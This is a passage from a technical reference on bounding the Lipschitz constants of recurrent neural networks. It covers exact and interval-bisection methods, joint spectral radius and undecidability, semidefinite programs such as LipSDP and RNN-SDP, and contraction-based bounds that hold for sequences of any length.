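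LipMIP has a different problem because it accepts either slope at the corner of a ReLU. Its result is still exact for almost every choice of weights in an ordinary network. The exceptions are networks in which the corners of different units coincide in too many places. Unrolled networks repeat their weights, so they make up a vanishingly small subset of all networks, and a guarantee for almost every network need not cover any of them. The disguised linear network above is one of the exceptions. Both of its units are at their corners at the zero sequence, so LipMIP may switch both on and return the inflated constant, which is a valid upper bound but not exact. LipBaB avoids this error by requiring each unit to be strictly on or strictly off, up to the tolerance of its solver.

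Exact methods exist for the related problem of finding which outputs a recurrent network can produce from a given set of inputs. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) report an exact method 10 times faster than earlier methods and an approximate one 100 to 5,000 times faster, which gives a sense of how much more computation exactness takes. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also approximate when bounding the Lipschitz constant, by relaxing the problem to a semidefinite program.

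### Interval bounds and bisection

Guo and colleagues' method for recurrent networks divides up the input region rather than the slope patterns. It extends a method for feed-forward networks from *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022).

The method starts with a box of input sequences, in which each entry of each input has a lower and an upper limit. Interval arithmetic propagates these limits through the network to give a range for every value that enters an activation function. Each range determines a range of slopes for that function. If a ReLU unit's range includes zero, its slope can be anything from 0 to 1, which is Clarke's gradient at the corner. Multiplying the ranges of slopes by the weights gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The largest norm of any matrix with entries in those ranges is an upper bound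 on the Lipschitz constant in that box.

This bound is usually too high, because interval arithmetic treats the slopes as independent. Bisecting the box and repeating the calculation on each part lowers it. The Jacobian's norm at any single input sequence is a lower bound on the constant, so any part whose upper bound is below the best lower bound can be discarded.

Take the network h_t = tanh(x_t − 2h_{t−1}) with h_0 = 0 and y_t = h_t, run for two steps, with x_1 between 0 and 1 and x_2 between 1 and 2. The first slope is largest at x_1 = 0. The second is largest where x_2 = 2 tanh(x_1), which requires x_1 to be at least 0.55. No input achieves both, but the interval calculation assumes that one does and gives a bound of √5, or 2.24. At x_1 = 0.45 and x_2 = 1 the Jacobian's norm is 1.878, which serves as the lower bound. Halving both sides of every remaining box in each round gives:

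| Round | Boxes checked | Boxes kept | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.00 |

The true constant in this region is 1.88. Three rounds of the method prove that the constant lies between 1.878 and 2.00, and that the worst input has x_1 between 0.25 and 0.5 and x_2 between 1 and 1.25. Guo and colleagues also obtain a certified estimate of the constant and locate the least robust part of the input domain. They tested their implementation on basic recurrent networks of the kind used in this reference.

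Li proves in her doctoral thesis, *Non-algebraic domains for system analysis*, that the feed-forward algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that its bounds are always valid and that further bisection brings them as close to the true constant as desired. Interval arithmetic can also round the ends of every interval outwards, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the result.

Bisection scales differently from counting slope patterns. Extra hidden units only slow each evaluation, but every input entry at every time step adds a dimension to the box. Halving all sides of a box gives 2^(mN) parts for m inputs and N steps. That is 32 parts for one input over 5 steps, about a million for one input over 20 steps, and about 10¹⁸ for three inputs over 20 steps. Discarding parts helps only if the bounds are tight enough to rule them out early. The method therefore suits short sequences with few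 inputs, even if the hidden state is fairly large.

Tighter bounds in each box reduce the number of boxes needed. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats the calculation of the Clarke Jacobian as a second network running backwards, and bounds it with linear functions in place of plain intervals. An older interval method called RecurJac turns out to be a looser special case. (The name refers to recursion over layers, not to recurrent networks.)

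### Growth over unlimited horizons

Any method that unrolls the network needs a fixed horizon. To find out whether one finite constant covers every horizon, we need to know how fast products of the matrices D W_h can grow when the slope matrices D are chosen freely. This rate is the joint spectral radius:

ρ = lim_{k→∞} max ‖D_k W_h D_{k−1} W_h … D_1 W_h‖^{1/k}

The maximum is over all slope matrices with entries between 0 and 1, but only the 2^n on/off matrices need to be checked, for the reason given earlier. ρ is the same in every norm.

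If ρ is below 1, the effect of an old input fades geometrically, so both the final-output and the whole-sequence constant have finite bounds that hold at every horizon. If W_x has full row rank, the inputs are unrestricted and W_out is invertible, then the largest possible effect of an input k steps ago behaves like ρ^k, and for ρ above 1 the constant grows exponentially with the horizon. If some slope patterns are unreachable, ρ is only an upper bound on the growth rate. The disguised linear network, for example, has a ρ of 1.8 but a true rate of 0.9. With restricted inputs, too, ρ is only an upper bound. The network h_t = tanh(1.1h_{t−1} + x_t) has ρ = 1.1, but if h_0 is zero and its inputs always lie between 2 and 3, the effect of an old input shrinks at least a hundredfold with each step.

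The joint spectral radius ρ is never larger than the spectral norm of W_h and can be much smaller. For the two-unit network that forgets after two steps, the spectral norm is 2 and ρ is 0. ρ is easy to compute if W_h is symmetric, when it equals the spectral norm, or if W_h has no negative entries. In the second case ρ equals the largest absolute eigenvalue of W_h, because switching units off cannot increase any entry of the product.

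*Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco, 2025) generalises the joint spectral radius from matrices to a class of nonlinear layers that includes ReLU layers with non-negative weights and biases. The generalised radius also limits how fast two trajectories can separate, but it measures distance by the logarithm of the largest ratio between entries, so it does not directly give a Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm.

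For general matrices, each product length k gives an upper and a lower bound on ρ. The upper bound is the largest norm among the products, raised to the power 1/k, and the lower bound is their largest absolute eigenvalue, raised to the same power. Both approach ρ as k grows, but the number of products grows as 2^(nk). If ρ is below or above 1, a long enough search will prove it, but if ρ is exactly 1, the search may never end.

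No method can close this gap for all matrices, because Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1. But the theorem is about arbitrary matrices, and the matrices D W_h all come from a single W_h, so it does not by itself show that the question is undecidable for recurrent networks. The question is decidable in the symmetric and non-negative cases.

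### What no algorithm can decide

A second theorem applies to recurrent networks directly. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix W_h, whether the network h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1}) is globally asymptotically stable. This network has no inputs or biases, and its activation σ leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to the nearer limit. It is globally asymptotically stable if every starting state converges to zero and states that start near zero stay near it.

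In the proof, such networks simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by encoding the contents of the machine's memory in the digits of the network's state. The proof then uses Hooper's older theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine halts from every configuration.

Here the network is stable exactly when L_k, the Lipschitz constant of the map from h_0 to h_k, tends to zero as k grows. If the network is stable, then after some number of steps no state reaches the clipping limits. Each later step multiplies the difference between two states by W_h, these differences tend to zero, and so does L_k. Conversely, if L_k tends to zero, every trajectory approaches the one that starts and stays at zero, so the network is stable. Since no algorithm can decide whether the network is stable, none can decide whether L_k tends to zero.

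The same is true of a question that matters more in practice, namely whether the whole-sequence constant, with h_0 counted as an input, has a single finite bound for all horizons. Such a bound exists exactly when the network is stable. If L_k is below 1 for some k, then repeating those k steps shrinks differences geometrically, so the total effect of h_0 on the sequence is finite. If L_k never falls below 1 and grows without limit, the whole-sequence constant grows with it. If L_k never falls below 1 but stays bounded, then for any horizon N we can find two starting states whose trajectories stay a comparable distance apart for all N steps, so the whole-sequence constant grows at least in proportion to √N.

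This result extends to ReLU networks with biases, because two ReLU units can replace each clipped unit: σ(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. It does not settle the question for tanh.

For a fixed horizon, the problem is decidable because a clipped-linear or ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and an algorithm can check them all, given enough time. When the horizon is not fixed, the theorem rules out any test that always finishes and gives the right answer for every network. Sufficient conditions are still possible. For example, a spectral norm of W_h below 1 proves that a finite bound exists.

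The difficulty lies in proving that a network is unstable. Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure that confirms stability whenever it holds. It checks that all eigenvalues of W_h are below 1 in absolute value, then applies the network repeatedly to the whole cube of possible states until none of the resulting states touches the clipping limits. If the network is unstable, the procedure runs forever, and we cannot compute a time limit after which it would be safe to conclude that the network is unstable. For infinitely many n, there is a network with n clipped units whose state eventually stops depending on h_0 entirely, but only after more than 2^n steps, and the same holds for any other computable function of n in place of 2^n. If the state of a linear network with n units ever stops depending on h_0 entirely, it does so within n steps.

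## How does semidefinite programming tighten the bound?

The product of weight norms is quick to compute but loose, and exact methods take exponential time. Semidefinite programming is between the two in both tightness and speed. A semidefinite program is a convex optimisation problem that constrains a matrix to have no positive eigenvalues (or no negative ones). Solvers can get as close as desired to its optimum in polynomial time. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses such a program, called LipSDP, to bound the Lipschitz constant of feed-forward networks. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, no other method with a polynomial-time guarantee gives tighter bounds. Hamelbeck and Schiffer apply the same idea to an unrolled recurrent network and call the result RNN-SDP.

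Both methods rest on one fact about activation functions. Run the network on two different inputs and look at a single unit. Let Δv be the difference between the two values that enter its activation function, and Δφ the difference between the two values that leave it. For tanh and ReLU, the ratio Δφ/Δv lies between 0 and 1. Without the fraction, this condition is

Δφ (Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0

which holds exactly when Δφ lies between 0 and Δv. If the slopes lie between α and β instead, the condition is (Δφ − αΔv)(βΔv − Δφ) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use the range from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid function too. That is valid but wasteful, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, as Luo and colleagues prove.

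### One neuron

Take a network with a single neuron, y = c φ(wx). To prove that its Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ, we need c²Δφ² − ρΔx² ≤ 0 for every pair of inputs. The slope condition tells us that 2λ Δφ(wΔx − Δφ) is never negative, where λ is any non-negative number we like, known as a multiplier. So it is enough to find a λ for which

c²Δφ² − ρΔx² + 2λ Δφ(wΔx − Δφ) ≤ 0

holds for all numbers Δx and Δφ, including combinations that the neuron cannot produce. For the combinations it can produce, the last term is at least zero, so the first two must add up to zero or less.

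The left side is a quadratic form in Δx and Δφ. Its matrix has rows (−ρ, λw) and (λw, c² − 2λ), and the inequality holds for all numbers exactly when this matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For a two-by-two matrix, that means 2λ ≥ c² and

ρ(2λ − c²) ≥ λ²w²

The smallest possible ρ is therefore λ²w²/(2λ − c²). This is lowest at λ = c², where ρ = c²w² and the bound on the Lipschitz constant is |cw|. This bound is exact because both tanh and ReLU reach a slope of 1. A poorer choice of λ still gives a valid bound, such as 1.15|cw| for λ = 2c².

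For one neuron, the product of weight norms is also |cw|. Semidefinite programming gives a tighter bound when there are several neurons, because each gets its own multiplier. For the earlier example, tanh(3x) − tanh(2x), the product bound is 5.1. Multipliers of 1 and 1.5 give a bound of 3, the lowest that holds if each slope can be anything from 0 to 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also offer LipSDP-Layer, a variant that needs less computation because it uses one multiplier for all the neurons in a layer. It gives a bound of 3.05 here.

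### The program for a whole sequence

RNN-SDP stacks everything that happens in a run of N steps into one long vector:

z = (x_1, …, x_N, h_0, h_1, …, h_N)

With m inputs per step and n hidden units, z has mN + n(N+1) entries. Let Δz be the difference between the vectors of two runs. The bound we want is

‖W_out Δh_N‖² − ρ (‖Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖² + ‖Δh_0‖²) ≤ 0

and the left side equals Δzᵀ M Δz for a block-diagonal matrix M. Its blocks are −ρI for the inputs and for h_0, zero for h_1 to h_{N−1}, and W_outᵀW_out for h_N.

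Unless W_out is zero, M has a positive eigenvalue. A vector Δz that is nonzero only in h_N can make the form positive, although no network changes its last state when nothing else has changed. The program has to rule out such vectors, and it does so with the slope conditions. The value entering the activation function at step t changes by W_hΔh_{t−1} + W_xΔx_t, since the bias cancels, and the value leaving it changes by Δh_t. Give each unit at each step its own multiplier, and let Λ_t be the diagonal matrix of the n multipliers at step t. Adding up all nN slope conditions gives

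2 Σ_t Δh_tᵀ Λ_t (W_h Δh_{t−1} + W_x Δx_t − Δh_t) ≥ 0

for every pair of runs. The left side is again a quadratic form, Δzᵀ Q Δz. If A is the matrix that takes Δz to the changes entering the activation functions, B the matrix that takes it to the changes leaving them, and T the diagonal matrix of all the multipliers, then

Q = AᵀTB + BᵀTA − 2BᵀTB

(In Hamelbeck and Schiffer's general formula, A and B appear side by side and T has only n multipliers. The dimensions match only if A stands above B, as in LipSDP, and T has nN.)

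Now suppose that M + Q has no positive eigenvalue. Then for any two runs of the network,

Δzᵀ M Δz ≤ Δzᵀ (M + Q) Δz ≤ 0

The first step holds because ΔzᵀQΔz is nonnegative, and the second follows from the eigenvalue condition. So √ρ is a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the final output, with h_0 counted as an input. Because the weights are fixed, M + Q is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program.

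This program always has a solution. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows this for one hidden layer. For a recurrent network, we can construct a solution from the product formula. Let a be the spectral norm of W_h, set r_0 = 1 and r_t = a² r_{t−1} + ‖W_x‖², and give every unit at step t the multiplier ρ/r_t. The eigenvalue condition then holds with ρ = ‖W_out‖² r_N, which is the square of the product formula, so the optimum of RNN-SDP is never above the product formula. The method therefore works at any fixed horizon, whether or not the network is stable. Stability only matters for keeping the bound finite as the horizon grows without limit, although Hamelbeck and Schiffer present stable training as a precondition.

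The optimum can also be far below the product formula. For the two-unit network that forgets after two steps, the product formula gives 1,182 at N = 10, but the exact constant is √5 at every horizon of two or more steps. Three nonzero multipliers are enough to prove this. They are 1 for each unit at the last step and 5 for the second unit at the step before. All earlier multipliers are zero because earlier inputs have no effect on the output.

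### Where the bound is still loose

The program uses only the slope conditions, so it lets the slope of every unit at every step take any value between 0 and 1. Every choice of slopes produces changes that satisfy all the inequalities in Q, so the bound has to cover that choice even if no input sequence produces those slopes.

RNN-SDP therefore cannot give a bound below about 170,000 at 20 steps for the disguised linear network from the previous section, although the true Lipschitz constant is 2.28.

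*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) reports a related failure for MaxMin, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. When MaxMin is rewritten with ReLUs, LipSDP fails to recover this constant. However, the result depends on which ReLU formula is used. If we write the larger of two numbers a and b as b + ReLU(a − b) and the smaller as a − ReLU(a − b), the slope condition for that single ReLU is enough to prove a constant of 1.

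The multipliers introduce a second, usually smaller loss, because the bound they give can exceed the maximum over free slopes. For example, a network that sums the outputs of three ReLU units, whose incoming weights are vectors of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart, has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The maximum over free slopes is also 1. The best multipliers, 1.5 for each unit, give a bound of 1.06, while the product of weight norms gives 2.12.

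### Narrowing the slopes from the input range

If the inputs stay within known limits, the activation functions cannot take some slopes. Hamelbeck and Schiffer use this to refine the bound for tanh networks. They use interval arithmetic, as in the previous section, to find the range of values that can enter each activation function, given limits on each input and a range of −1 to 1 for each entry of h_0. The smallest slope in that range, α, is at the end farther from zero. The largest, β, is at the end nearer to zero, or equals 1 if the range contains zero. Each unit at each step then has its own α and β in the slope condition, and the rest of the program stays the same.

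This works very well for the scalar network h_t = tanh(0.9h_{t−1} + x_t) with inputs between 2 and 3. The value entering tanh is at least 1.10 at the first step, 2.72 at the second and 2.89 at the third, so the slope of tanh is at most 0.36, 0.017 and 0.012 at those steps. The bound for long horizons matches the true local constant of about 0.012.

The upper limit β falls below 1 only if the range excludes zero. Engineers usually scale network inputs to a range centred on zero, such as −1 to 1. At the first step, a unit's range then excludes zero only if the absolute value of its bias exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. For most units, the refinement can therefore only raise the lower limit α. A higher α tightens the bound when terms partly cancel. In tanh(3x) − tanh(2x), if x stays between −0.25 and 0.25, the slope of the second tanh is at least 0.79, so the second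 term always cancels part of the first. This lowers the bound from 3 to 1.43, while the true constant is 1. In trained networks, the average gain was only 1.1%.

The refined bound is also only local, and the intervals widen from step to step. With tanh, the state always stays between −1 and 1, but ReLU has no such limit, so the intervals can keep growing. Kuang and colleagues note more generally that this kind of propagation becomes uninformative when the input region is large.

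### The size of the program

For 3 inputs, 32 hidden units and 100 steps, M + Q has 3 × 100 + 32 × 101 = 3,532 rows. The unknowns are ρ and 3,200 multipliers. In Fazlyab and colleagues' 2019 experiments, LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron took 5 seconds for a single layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. The 3,000-unit problem has a similar number of multipliers to this one, but its matrix has a different structure.

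Each program bounds only the last output, so covering a whole run takes N programs, one for each length. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of rows, solving all the programs for N = 100 takes about 26 times as long as solving the largest one.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer need all N programs only because they count h_0 as an input. If h_0 is fixed and the slope limits are the same at every step, the longest program is enough. Setting Δx_1 and Δh_1 to zero in the program for N + 1 steps leaves the program for N steps, so any ρ that works for the longer sequence also works for the shorter one. When h_0 counts as an input, the bound can fall as the horizon grows, so the largest value may come from a shorter program.

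Another way to use a single program is to put W_outᵀW_out in the block of M for every state from h_1 to h_N. The result bounds the whole-sequence constant, so it is also a valid but looser bound for each output.

Fazlyab and colleagues reduce the computation for deep networks by splitting them into pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the bounds. They bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 units in 12 minutes this way. But only one number passes from each piece to the next, so the method loses information about which directions a piece stretches. The product of weight norms is loose for the same reason.

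### Splitting the program without loss

The matrix M + Q consists mostly of zeros, since each state interacts only with the input at the same step and the states just before and after it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace LipSDP's one large constraint with many small ones, and proves that the optimum stays the same. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) splits the constraint in an equivalent way by treating the layers of a network as the time steps of a system. It introduces a matrix at each layer that measures the size of a change there, and requires that this size never grows from one layer to the next.

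An unrolled recurrent network needs one more term, for the new input at each step. The requirement at step t becomes

Δh_tᵀ X_t Δh_t ≤ Δh_{t−1}ᵀ X_{t−1} Δh_{t−1} + ρ‖Δx_t‖²

with X_0 = ρI and X_N = W_outᵀW_out. Adding up the N inequalities cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves the Lipschitz bound. Each one follows from an eigenvalue condition on a matrix with rows for h_{t−1}, x_t and h_t only. In the example above, that means 100 matrices with 67 rows each in place of one with 3,532. The theorem that Xue and colleagues use covers this pattern of zeros too, so the split costs no accuracy.

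Splitting the constraint adds about 52,000 unknowns, because each of the 99 intermediate matrices X_t has 528 free entries, so it is faster only for long chains. In experiments by Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, the single large constraint was faster for networks of up to 8 layers, and the split version was faster beyond that. For 32 layers of 64 units, four blocks of eight layers were fastest. Xue and colleagues tested 50 random networks and found that splitting had the clearest advantage beyond 20 layers. Recurrent networks often run for 100 steps or more, so they should benefit.

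*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) goes further and chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, from input to output. The split is still exact, but choosing the multipliers in sequence can give a looser bound than optimising them together. The main algorithm solves a small semidefinite program at each layer, taking the next layer's weights into account. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all the units in a layer the same multiplier, computed from a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times for deep networks.

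For a recurrent network, the calculation again needs an extra term for the inputs. Start with P_0 = I and compute at each step

F_t = W_h P_{t−1}⁻¹ W_hᵀ + W_x W_xᵀ

P_t = Λ_t − ¼ Λ_t F_t Λ_t

where the multipliers in Λ_t are scaled differently from those in RNN-SDP. The squared bound for the output at step t is the spectral norm of W_out P_t⁻¹ W_outᵀ. The fast version sets every multiplier at step t to 2/‖F_t‖. As P_t does not depend on later steps, one pass gives the bounds for all N outputs, using only matrices with n rows, and none of these bounds exceeds the product formula.

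How much accuracy this gives up depends on the network. For the two-unit network that forgets after two steps, the methods adapted in this way give the following bounds at N = 10:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Exact constant | 2.24 |
| RNN-SDP, all multipliers optimised together | 2.24 |
| ECLipsE, one step at a time | 2.24 |
| ECLipsE-Fast, one multiplier per step | 60.1 |
| Product formula | 1,182 |

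These adaptations are short, but they do not appear in the papers. Xue and colleagues treat feed-forward networks, as do Xu and Sivaranjani. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer include layers that process a sequence with a linear recurrence, but the activation functions lie outside the recurrence. Hamelbeck and Schiffer state their program with a single large constraint. The closest work is by Wang and colleagues, who place a feed-forward network in a feedback loop with a linear system and split the resulting program. The size of their final constraint depends on the widths of the network's last two layers, not on its depth. However, they do not unroll the loop over time.

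### An error in the original multipliers

LipSDP originally had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which Fazlyab and colleagues described as the most accurate. Besides one multiplier per neuron, it had a multiplier for every pair of neurons. The reasoning was that all neurons use the same activation function, so the slope condition should also hold between two of them. For neurons i and j, the claimed inequality is

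(Δφ_i − Δφ_j) ((Δv_i − Δv_j) − (Δφ_i − Δφ_j)) ≥ 0

This is false, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed with a counterexample. Take two ReLU units. The value entering the first rises from −1.5 to 0, and the value entering the second rises from 0 to 1. Then Δv is 1.5 for the first unit and 1 for the second, while Δφ is 0 and 1. The left side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper's version has an extra factor of 2 and should come to −3. It prints −2, but the sign is what matters.)

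The proof mistakenly treats Δφ_i and Δφ_j as two values of the same function, which would satisfy a slope condition. Each is a change measured from its own unit's starting point. Because the two units start on different parts of the curve, the same change in their inputs can change their outputs by different amounts.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues show how wrong the resulting bound can be, using a network that computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5 and has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.93. Any change in x changes the inputs to both tanh units by the same amount. The false inequality then implies that their outputs also change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. The program therefore "certifies" every positive number as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With one multiplier per neuron, it gives a correct bound of 1.

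Xue and colleagues had also used paired multipliers, and they added a footnote that in general only the unpaired version certifies the constant. They write that the LipSDP paper has since been amended too. LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. A program with false constraints can return values below the true constant, so the original LipSDP paper's remark that the paired variant nearly matched a simple lower bound is not evidence of accuracy. That lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, is not always valid either. For the earlier example with y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), it is a million, but the true constant is zero.

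The counterexample also rules out multipliers that link time steps in a recurrent network, even though these might seem to capture the reuse of the same units at every step. With W_h = 0 and a single ReLU unit, let x_1 rise from −1.5 to 0 and x_2 from 0 to 1. The unit's values at steps 1 and 2 then match those of the two units above, and the inequality between the two steps fails. RNN-SDP uses only unpaired multipliers, so the error does not affect it.

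Paired multipliers are valid if one of the two runs is fixed and all its units are at the same point of the activation curve, as when a network without biases is compared with its own all-zero run. In that case, they can help prove stability or bound the plain gain, but they cannot bound the Lipschitz constant, which covers all pairs of runs. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses multipliers that link ReLU units to bound the sensitivity at one fixed input, and cites earlier uses in the stability analysis of recurrent networks. A program that links time steps and gives a valid bound for all pairs would have to include the biases and the actual values in both runs, and would need about twice as many rows.

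## Is there a bound that holds for sequences of any length?

The programs in the previous section fix the sequence length in advance, so a bound computed for 100 steps is not guaranteed to hold for 101. Whether a network has a single finite bound that holds for every length depends on its stability.

For sequences of a fixed length, the Lipschitz constant is finite even if the network is unstable. This follows from the product rule for composed functions, which Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2024) state for any norm in *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications*.

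Without stability, the constant can grow without limit as the horizon grows, even if the states stay within limits. Manchester and colleagues point out that a network with sigmoid activations always has bounded states but can still be chaotic, with nearby trajectories rapidly moving apart. A simpler failure needs only one unit:

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), y_t = h_t, h_0 = 0

Suppose the first input is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in another, and all later inputs are zero. At first, the gap between the states roughly doubles at each step. By step 13 the states are 0.946 and −0.946, and they settle at 0.957 and −0.957. The input change has size 0.002, but the change over the whole output sequence grows roughly as 1.91√N, so no bound on the whole-sequence constant holds for every length. The same is true of any network whose output permanently records which of two finite input sequences it received.

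### Contraction

A network is contracting if it forgets its initial state at a geometric rate. For any two initial states a and b, and any input sequence that both runs share, the states must satisfy

‖h_t^a − h_t^b‖ ≤ K α^t ‖a − b‖

with a contraction factor α below 1. The constant K allows a temporary increase before the decay sets in.

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use a stricter definition with K = 1, so the gap must shrink at every step. For a tanh network, a spectral norm of W_h below 1 guarantees this. They also quantify how quickly the effect of old inputs fades. If α is 0.9, the inputs have size at most 1 and ‖W_x‖ is 1, then the last 66 inputs determine the state to within 0.01.

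In Miller and Hardt's 2019 experiments, this constraint did little harm to performance. After each training step, they reduced any singular value of W_h that had reached 1. On a word-prediction task, the constrained tanh network had a perplexity of 143.5, slightly better than the unconstrained network's 146.7. On a character-prediction task, it was slightly worse, at 1.9 bits per character against 1.8. They conclude that when the two kinds of network perform alike, either the task does not need long memory or the unconstrained network does not have it.

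A spectral norm below 1 is still more than contraction requires, because it insists on the ordinary Euclidean norm. We can measure the gap between two states with a weighted norm instead:

‖v‖_P = √(vᵀPv)

where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If every step shrinks the weighted gap by a factor α, the network is contracting in the ordinary norm too, with the same α. K is then the square root of the ratio between P's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

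The two-unit network that forgets after two steps has a W_h with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). One step turns a gap of (v_1, v_2) into at most (2v_2, 0). With P = diag(1, 16), the squared weighted size of the gap is v_1² + 16v_2² before the step and at most 4v_2² after it. Each step therefore at least halves the weighted gap, although the spectral norm of W_h is 2. Here K is 4, so the ordinary gap after one step is at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the original gap, which is exactly the largest increase the network can produce.

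### Finding the weights

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, turn the search for P into a linear matrix inequality. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the network contracts by a factor α in the norm given by P if there is a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries for which the matrix with block rows

(−α²P, W_hᵀQ)

(QW_h, P − 2Q)

has no positive eigenvalue.

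The proof works like the one for the semidefinite programs in the previous section, with the entries of Q as the multipliers. The inequality to prove is now ΔφᵀPΔφ ≤ α²ΔhᵀPΔh, where Δh is the gap before the step and Δφ is the gap after it.

For a given W_h and α, the matrix is linear in the unknowns P and Q, so a standard solver can search for them. Repeating the search with different values of α finds the best factor. The matrix has only twice as many rows as the network has hidden units (64 rows for 32 units), and it does not depend on the horizon.

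When P and Q are the identity, the inequality holds exactly when the spectral norm of W_h is at most α, so the old test is a special case. In the two-unit example, P = Q = diag(1, 16) satisfies the inequality with α = 0.5.

P does not have to be diagonal, and a non-diagonal P can give a smaller factor. Let W_h have rows (0.9, −0.9) and (0.9, −0.9). Its spectral norm is 1.8, and no diagonal weighting brings the factor below 1.8. But with Q equal to the identity and P having rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), the inequality holds for α = 0.95. This works because both units receive the same input from the previous state, and the next step uses only the difference between their outputs. When both slopes are equal, the effect of the previous state cancels. In the worst case, one slope is 1 and the other is 0, which multiplies the effect by 0.9.

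Here are the best factors for three matrices from this reference, next to the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth possible when the slopes are chosen freely:

| Rows of W_h | Spectral norm | Best factor from the inequality | Joint spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), (0, 0) | 2 | any above 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.9), (0.9, −0.9) | 1.8 | any above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.9, −0.9), (−0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

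The third matrix belongs to the ReLU network that is equivalent to a linear network with factor 0.9. That network is contracting, but the inequality cannot prove this because it also has to cover the identity activation, under which gaps can grow by a factor of 1.8 per step.

The full title of the paper by Gokhale and colleagues includes the word "sharp", but their general theorem gives only a sufficient condition: if the inequality has a solution, the network contracts. They prove an equivalence for a related inequality covering slopes between −1 and 1, which has a solution exactly when some diagonal weighting makes W_h itself shrink every vector. For continuous-time networks with symmetric weights and slopes between 0 and 1, they recover the best contraction rate. The discrete-time inequality is also tight for symmetric W_h, because the spectral norm then equals the largest absolute eigenvalue,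 and no norm can give a smaller factor when all slopes are 1. A network may still be stable if the inequality has no solution. Any computable test that guarantees stability will miss some stable networks, because no algorithm can decide stability for every network.

Gokhale and colleagues also give a formula, with free parameters, for all the weight matrices that pass their continuous-time test, and they use it to train image classifiers. Their network reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 134,000 parameters. An earlier network with a similar guarantee needed 854,000 parameters to reach 82.0%. The wider choice of weights may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the new network's weights also depend on the image.

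### From contraction to a gain

Contraction concerns two runs with the same inputs but different initial states, while the Lipschitz constant concerns runs with different inputs. Schulze and colleagues treat these as separate properties and require their network to satisfy both.

For the basic recurrent network, contraction in a weighted norm does imply a finite gain. At each step the old gap shrinks by α, and the new input adds at most a fixed multiple of its own change. Adding up these contributions, as in the product formula, bounds the whole-sequence constant by

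K ‖W_out‖ ‖W_x‖ / (1 − α)

at every horizon. The two-unit network has K = 4 and α = 0.5, which gives 8. Among weights of the form diag(1, w), w = 16 makes this bound smallest. The product formula grows without limit here, but 8 is still well above the true limit of 1 + √2, or 2.41.

A better method bounds the gain directly, without going through α. Define V(Δh) = ΔhᵀPΔh, and suppose that at every step, for every pair of runs,

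V(Δh_t) − V(Δh_{t−1}) ≤ γ²‖Δx_t‖² − ‖Δy_t‖²

Control engineers call V a storage function and the condition a dissipation inequality. V measures how much of the past input changes remains in the state. It can increase by at most the amount the new input change supplies minus the change that appears in the output.

Now add up the inequality from step 1 to step N, as Manchester and colleagues do in their tutorial. On the left, every intermediate value of V cancels:

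V(Δh_N) − V(Δh_0) ≤ γ² (‖Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖²) − (‖Δy_1‖² + … + ‖Δy_N‖²)

V is never negative, and V(Δh_0) is zero if both runs start from the same state. The total squared output change is then at most γ² times the total squared input change. Since N was arbitrary, γ is an incremental ℓ2 gain for sequences of any length.

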